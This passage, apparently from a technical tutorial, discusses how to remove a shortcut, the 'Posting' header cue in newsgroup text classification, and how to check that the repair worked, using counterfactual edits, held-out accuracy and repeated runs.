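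Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage in Delzer and Bender's comparison because it works best on documents or images that the network hasn't seen, and they reused training images so that every method had the same data. In most tests, the network already classified these images perfectly, so there was almost nothing to correct. For the follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still made mistakes, last-layer retraining gained ten points.

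Two of the study's difficulties should be smaller with text. First, most of the methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and an automatic clustering method failed to provide usable labels in four of the nine tests. A simple search can find the posts that contain "Posting", although a shortcut based on writing style would be as hard to label as one in an image. Second, the validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, so the model with the best validation score often did poorly on the test images. A developer can make more examples of a rare group by pasting header lines into posts, which is much less work than changing a photograph convincingly.

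The ranking of the methods, however, may not carry over to text. An image generator can change a tint and leave the rest of the image intact, but a program that edits text often changes more than one property or leaves a sentence broken. Ravuru and Srivastava found that the best method differed even between two text tasks.

### Checking that a repair worked

The first check is to repeat the tests that confirmed the shortcut, using posts that played no part in the repair. These tests delete "Posting" from atheism posts and add it to Christianity posts. If the repair worked, these edits should now change only about as many predictions as the same edits with an equally common, unrelated word.

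A repair that added edited documents to the training set has trained the model on the same kind of edit that this test uses. The model may have learned to ignore the removal of "Posting" from an otherwise complete header, but still react when the whole header is gone. The developer should therefore also test changes that the repair didn't use, such as deleting all header lines or replacing them with those of another post.

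The second check is accuracy on documents from elsewhere, because a good repair can lower the score on held-out data. FIND lost 2.5 points on held-out newsgroup posts, so anyone who judged it only by those posts would have rejected it. The developer should also look at each class separately. Repeating the repair with different random starting points helps too, because a three-point gain in a single run could easily be luck if results vary as much as BERT's did on HANS, where the standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points.

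If the model passes the removal test but does no better on outside documents, it may now rely on another misleading clue instead of "Posting". In Ross and colleagues' digit experiments, the network stopped using the gray patch after one round of automatic marking. In some cases it was using the patch again by the last round, when its other clues had also been penalized.

To look for a replacement, the developer has to search the repaired model for new minimal sets, as after each round of data cleaning. Delzer and Bender describe a suitable measure, the share of counterfactuals for which an expert agrees that the correct class has changed. For deleted words, the equivalent is the share of explanations that a reader accepts as good reasons for the label. That share should rise after a repair, provided the reader can recognize names and addresses.
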